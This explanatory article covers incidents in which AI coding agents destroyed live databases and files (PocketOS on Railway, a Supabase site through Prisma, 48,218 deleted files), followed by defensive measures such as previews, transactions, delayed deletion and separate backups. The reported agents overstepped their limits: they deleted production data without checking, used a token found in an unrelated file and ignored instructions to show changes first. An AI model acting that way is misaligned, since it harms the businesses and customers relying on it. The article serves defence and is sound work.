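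PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database in nine seconds. The founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a rehearsal version of the service, when it ran into mismatched login credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database's files.

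The agent sent this request to Railway, the company that hosted the database:

```
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

In this interface, a "mutation" is a write request. The identifier doesn't show whether the disk belongs to staging or production. The agent later replied to Crane that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked.

The agent's reply also quoted a rule from its instructions against running destructive commands in Git, a program that keeps the history of a project's files, unless the user requested them. Crane took this as an admission that the agent had broken its safety rules. The rule did not literally cover deleting a disk, although its purpose clearly applied. Crane's broader conclusion is sound, because a model may not follow its instructions and the hosting service has to enforce the limits.

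Crane and Railway agree that the agent used a Railway token, a string that works as a password for programs. The agent found the token in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for the company's services. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, instead describes a key for Amazon's cloud service.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether a safer token was available. Crane says that Railway's tokens cannot be restricted. In Railway's statement, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab lists tokens that cover an account, a workspace or a single project, and says that the token involved covered the whole account. A project token can also be restricted to one environment, such as staging. But the three types differ in how much of the account they cover, and Crane needed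 a token that could only change web addresses. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious.

The deletion appeared to erase the backups too. Crane points to a line in Railway's documentation warning that wiping a volume deletes its backups. The newest copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms faced customers whose bookings they could not find. Crane spent the day helping them reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data.

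Crane announced on 27 April that the data had been recovered, in a post quoted by Tom's Hardware. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable, but that Railway also keeps offsite backups for disasters. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had told Crane that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". Until that week, however, volumes deleted through Railway's programming interface were removed immediately, while those deleted through its website were removed after 48 hours. Both kinds of deletion are now delayed.

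Crane quotes a promise in Cursor's documentation that its guardrails can stop commands from destroying production environments. Crane also cites a Cursor team member's earlier admission, in December 2025, of a "critical bug" in the mode that is supposed to restrict the agent to reading.

### A live database in place of a disposable one, July 2026

A hobbyist developer was using Claude Opus 5 to rework the comparison pages of a personal website. The agent had direct access to the site's live Supabase database and permission to run commands and fix problems with its structure and content. About ten minutes later, the database's contents were gone. The fullest account is Antipov's (2026) article on the Russian site SecurityLab, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame").

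The agent was using Prisma, a tool that manages database structure and records each change in a file called a migration. To work out what structure a database should have, older versions of Prisma replay all the migrations on a second, disposable "shadow" database. They empty the shadow database at the start of every run, without asking for confirmation, because it is supposed to contain nothing of value.

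The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command that compares two versions of a database's structure, and gave the live database's address as that of the shadow database. Prisma therefore emptied the live database and began rebuilding it from outdated migrations. The reset affected all 22 tables, including those that held users, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared because the old migrations did not include them.

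The agent then stopped, checked for damage and told the developer what it had done. Backups and other sources supplied most of the content, but the developer had to rebuild parts of the site.

Prisma responded within days with an article on its website, *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026). It explains that hosted services such as Supabase often require developers to enter the shadow database's address by hand. The documentation warned against entering the live database's address, but nothing in the tool prevented it. Madden presents the new version, Prisma 8, as the remedy because it calculates changes without connecting to any database and has no shadow database to confuse with a real one.

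### 48,218 files, September 2026

Agents can also destroy live data outside databases. In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* attributes the story to a Reddit post that its author later deleted.

*Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) says the developer had told the agent to change only a test copy. The trouble came from a junction, a Windows entry that looks like a folder but leads to a folder elsewhere. If a test copy contains a junction to the real project, a clean-up program should remove only the junction. A program that follows the junction instead will delete the real project's files.

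The agent had written the clean-up script itself, and the script failed to recognise such links, according to *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, a report on the French site Developpez. The script destroyed the working folder and the local Git history. Git normally keeps that history inside the project's folder, so a developer without a copy elsewhere loses both the files and their earlier versions. The agent reported the damage with the words "I broke something", which Fadilpašić (2026) used as a headline.

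### Causes compared

| Incident | How the agent reached live data | Confirmation | Backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | It worked in development but could change production | It ignored the instruction to show changes first | A rollback restored the data |
| PocketOS | It found an account-wide token | Railway's programming interface required none | Offsite copies survived |
| Supabase project | The developer had connected it to the live database | Prisma empties a shadow database without asking | Backups restored part of the data |
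| 48,218 files | A link apparently led out of the test copy | The agent ran its own script | The script destroyed the local history |

All four agents crossed a boundary between a test area and a live one. The developers intended the boundary, and names often marked it, but the software didn't enforce it. This problem differs from ambiguity in a request, such as "last month", which can be read two ways. Lemkin's freeze and the September developer's restriction to a test copy were clear. At PocketOS, the agent added a deletion to a task that didn't call for one.

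In lesser-known cases, too, agents often mistook one location for another. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it while trying to correct an earlier error, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*. Madden describes an agent that was asked to change one field but dropped 87 tables in production, because a settings file pointed there.

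Madden argues, with good reason, that these are failures of tools, not agents. Prisma would have emptied the live database for a person who pasted the address into the wrong field, and Railway's interface would have carried out a person's deletion just as quickly. Tools also show agents how to bypass their protections. When a warning stops an automatic run, the error message may name the option that overrides it, and an agent trying to finish its task will probably use that option.

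But the tools don't explain why the PocketOS agent searched an unrelated file for a token, or why it chose to delete a disk to fix a login problem. Abdelwahab, whose company also had an interest in the answer, thinks agents are worse than people at judging how much damage a command can do. The practical argument for fixing the tools first is that a company can remove a dangerous command today but can't be sure the next model will never guess.

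A confirmation step that the agent couldn't complete itself could have interrupted three of these deletions. Crane suggests requiring the user to type the volume's name or approve the deletion by text message or email. An agent that can look up the name can also type it, so only approval through a separate channel meets this condition. Even then, the user has to read the message, and people approving agents' commands often miss dangerous ones.

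### Limits of incident reports

These stories show what can happen but not how often, because nobody has counted the sessions in which agents with the same access worked without trouble. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. The rate would be about one in 5,300 if those cases came from a million sessions, or about one in 5.3 million if they came from a billion. Cyera sells software for protecting data from AI agents, so its list is best used as leads to check.

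Three of the four incidents involved Claude models. That may reflect how many developers use them, how the models behave, or both. Without usage figures, the reports are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

The evidence also varies in quality. The Replit and PocketOS deletions are well supported, because the companies that ran the systems confirmed them. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* traces the July loss to one pseudonymous Reddit user. Of its three attached reports, one is the user's own post and another dates the loss to early August, after Antipov and Madden had already written about it. The account of the September loss depends on a post that no longer exists, so the number of articles about it adds little support.

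Accounts of these incidents contain further errors. In *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, Mallett (2026) says that Anthropic operates Cursor, but Anthropic supplied only the model. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to permanent data loss, although Lemkin recovered the data. Crane's account, written during the crisis, quotes Cooper's reply and shortly afterward says that Cooper had not responded publicly.

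Large losses are also easier to notice than small ones. An empty database stops a business within minutes. If an agent deletes three orders by mistake or changes one customer's address, the mistake may go unreported because nobody connects the later trouble with the agent.

### Previews

A preview shows what a command would do before it does it. For the shop's ambiguous deletion, the software can run the same conditions as a read request:

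```sql
SELECT order_id, order_date, amount
FROM orders
WHERE status = 'unpaid'
  AND order_date >= '2026-11-06'
  AND order_date <= '2026-12-06';
```

The manager would see orders 102, 104 and 105, with their dates, and could object to the one from 3 December. The software should then delete those three orders by number instead of running the conditions again, since another order may have arrived in the meantime. A list of orders doesn't show rows that a cascade will remove from other tables.

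Prisma 8 applies the idea to changes to a database's structure. It labels each planned operation, for example as additive or destructive. If an update to a development database would destroy data, an automatic run stops and lists the operations responsible. The user or agent can approve the list, and the approval covers only those operations. Older options for overriding warnings allowed whatever destruction the command turned out to cause.

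A preview only works if the agent's changes have to go through it. Railway's website already collected changes for review before applying them, but the PocketOS agent called the API directly. Lemkin told his agent to show him all changes first, but the agent could ignore that instruction.

The preview itself must also be harmless. In the July incident, the agent was running a comparison, which a developer could reasonably have assumed was a safe first step.

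Claude Code users reject the agent's plans far more often than its individual permission requests, so people may pay more attention to previews than to approval prompts. However, plans differ from database previews, and Railway and Prisma give no figures for how many mistakes their previews have prevented.

### Transactions and rollback

If the software runs the deletion inside a transaction, it can inspect the result before committing. This is stronger than a preview because the list comes from the deletion itself:

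```sql
BEGIN;

DELETE FROM orders
WHERE status = 'unpaid'
  AND order_date >= '2026-11-06'
  AND order_date <= '2026-12-06'
RETURNING order_id, order_date;

-- The list includes 3 December, so the software cancels
ROLLBACK;
```

The program that checks the list must control the final COMMIT command, since an agent that can send COMMIT itself can skip the check. The check also has to be quick, because anyone who tries to change one of those orders has to wait while the transaction is open. The shop therefore cannot leave the transaction open overnight for the manager to review.

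Prisma 8 attaches tests to each operation in a migration. When it adds a column, for instance, it checks first that the column is missing and afterwards that it exists. If the second test fails, Prisma abandons the migration and leaves the database unchanged. The tests catch operations that did not work as planned, but they don't catch an unwanted deletion that runs correctly.

A transaction doesn't protect a database when the disk it is stored on is deleted, as happened at PocketOS. After a commit, "rollback" instead means returning the whole system to an earlier saved state.

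Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, says that a rollback reverses everything after the chosen point, including the user's own edits, database changes and the agent's memory of the conversation. This suits an empty database much better than one in use. If an agent damaged three records on Monday and customers placed 200 orders before anyone noticed on Thursday, a rollback would also erase the orders. To keep them, someone would have to repair the three records individually, or restore the old state elsewhere and copy those records across.

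### Delayed deletion

Railway now waits 48 hours before deleting a volume, and the customer can cancel the deletion during that time. Another article by Abdelwahab describes how this works for changes made through the normal review process. When the user applies the changes, Railway starts an automated job, which starts a separate delayed job to delete the volume. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the delay to direct calls and to backups.

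A reply in sungkhum's thread on Railway's support forum, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, confirms that volumes already had a grace period before the incident. Railway had built the right safeguard but had not applied it to one way of deleting volumes.

The shop could delay the deletion of an order by marking the row:

```sql
UPDATE orders
SET deleted_at = now()
WHERE order_id = 104;
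```

A separate program would remove marked rows after, say, 30 days. Until then, clearing the mark restores the order. This works well for ordinary mistakes, but every text-to-SQL query must then exclude the marked rows. If the model omits that condition, the query will count deleted orders as live ones. The shop can avoid this by giving the model a view that contains only unmarked orders.

A delay helps only if someone notices the deletion in time. If data is deleted on a Friday afternoon, Railway's 48-hour delay ends on Sunday afternoon. That would have been long enough for PocketOS, whose customers discovered the loss on Saturday morning, but perhaps not for a company that closes at weekends.

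The delay must also cover the operation that destroys the data. In July, Prisma removed tables inside a database, but nobody had asked to delete the disk, so a delay on deleting disks would not have helped. A delay also does not preserve the old value when an UPDATE overwrites an address or a price.

### Database copies for agents

An agent that works on a copy of a database can make mistakes without changing the original. Madden describes a service planned by Prisma that would duplicate the production database, apply a proposed migration to the duplicate and report whether it worked. The agent would never hold the production password. Because the trial uses real data, it could expose problems that a small test database does not reveal, such as a customer record with a missing value.

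In all four incidents, the agent had a separate place to work, or acted as if it did, but still destroyed live data. Working on a copy protects the original only if the agent has no credentials for the original and nothing in the copy gives access to it. Labeling an environment "staging" does not separate it from live data. For an agent that only needs to answer questions, a read-only account on the copy is safer still.

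Software can also check that it has reached the right database before it changes anything. Prisma 8 stores a marker in each database that records the version of the database's structure, and it won't run a migration if the marker doesn't match the version the migration expects to start from. This would stop many migrations from running on the wrong database, but the marker would match in both staging and production if they had the same structure. Software would still need to check the database's identity.

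A full copy of the shop's database contains real names and addresses, so it needs the same protection against disclosure as the original. If the agent tests the payment reminder on the copy, it may email real customers.

### Separate backups

A backup protects data from an agent only if the agent's credentials do not allow it to delete the backup. Crane uses the word "snapshot" for a backup stored on the same volume as the data, which is partly fair because one command can delete both. Railway's offsite copies survived because the deletion did not reach them.

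Cross reports that in November 2026, Claude deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, while renumbering pages. Baude was lucky in the same way, because Dropbox, a file-storage service, had kept earlier versions where Claude could not reach them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to the production server wiped a finished season of a television series in October 2026, and the backup failed too.

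Copies of data in several places can still be lost together if one provider holds them all. In 2024 Google Cloud mistakenly deleted the systems of an Australian investment fund with $124 billion in assets, though no AI agent was involved. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) explains that keeping data in more than one region did not stop the deletion, and that a backup with another company saved the fund. On 20 May 2026, less than a month after Railway recovered PocketOS's data, Google Cloud blocked Railway's account and took it offline. Customers whose only backups were with Railway might have been unable to reach them that day.

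A company that has to restore from its newest backup loses the work done since that backup was made. At PocketOS, this was three months of work until Railway found the newer data. Older backups are also useful when someone discovers a mistake late, because last night's copy may already contain it. A company therefore needs to keep backups of several ages and practise restoring them. Until it has practised, it doesn't know how long a recovery will take or whether the files work.

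### Emails, payments and other outside effects

Restoring a database from a backup does not roll back the records that other companies hold. After PocketOS restored its three-month-old backup, some newer customers no longer had accounts in its database, but Stripe, its payment company, was still charging them. Crane expected the mismatch to take weeks to clear up. Recovering the full database presumably made this easier, although PocketOS would then have had to merge any bookings that customers had entered over the weekend with the older ones.

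Actions of this kind are safest to stop before they leave the system. The shop's software can store each email in a table as part of the same transaction that changes the order, and a separate program can send it ten minutes later. If the transaction fails, the database discards the email too. If the manager notices a mistake within those ten minutes, a person can cancel the email. The software can hold large refunds in the same way until somebody has checked the account number.

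After that, the shop can only make up for the mistake by sending a correction, asking for a payment back or apologising to Lindqvist for a demand that should have gone to Marsh.
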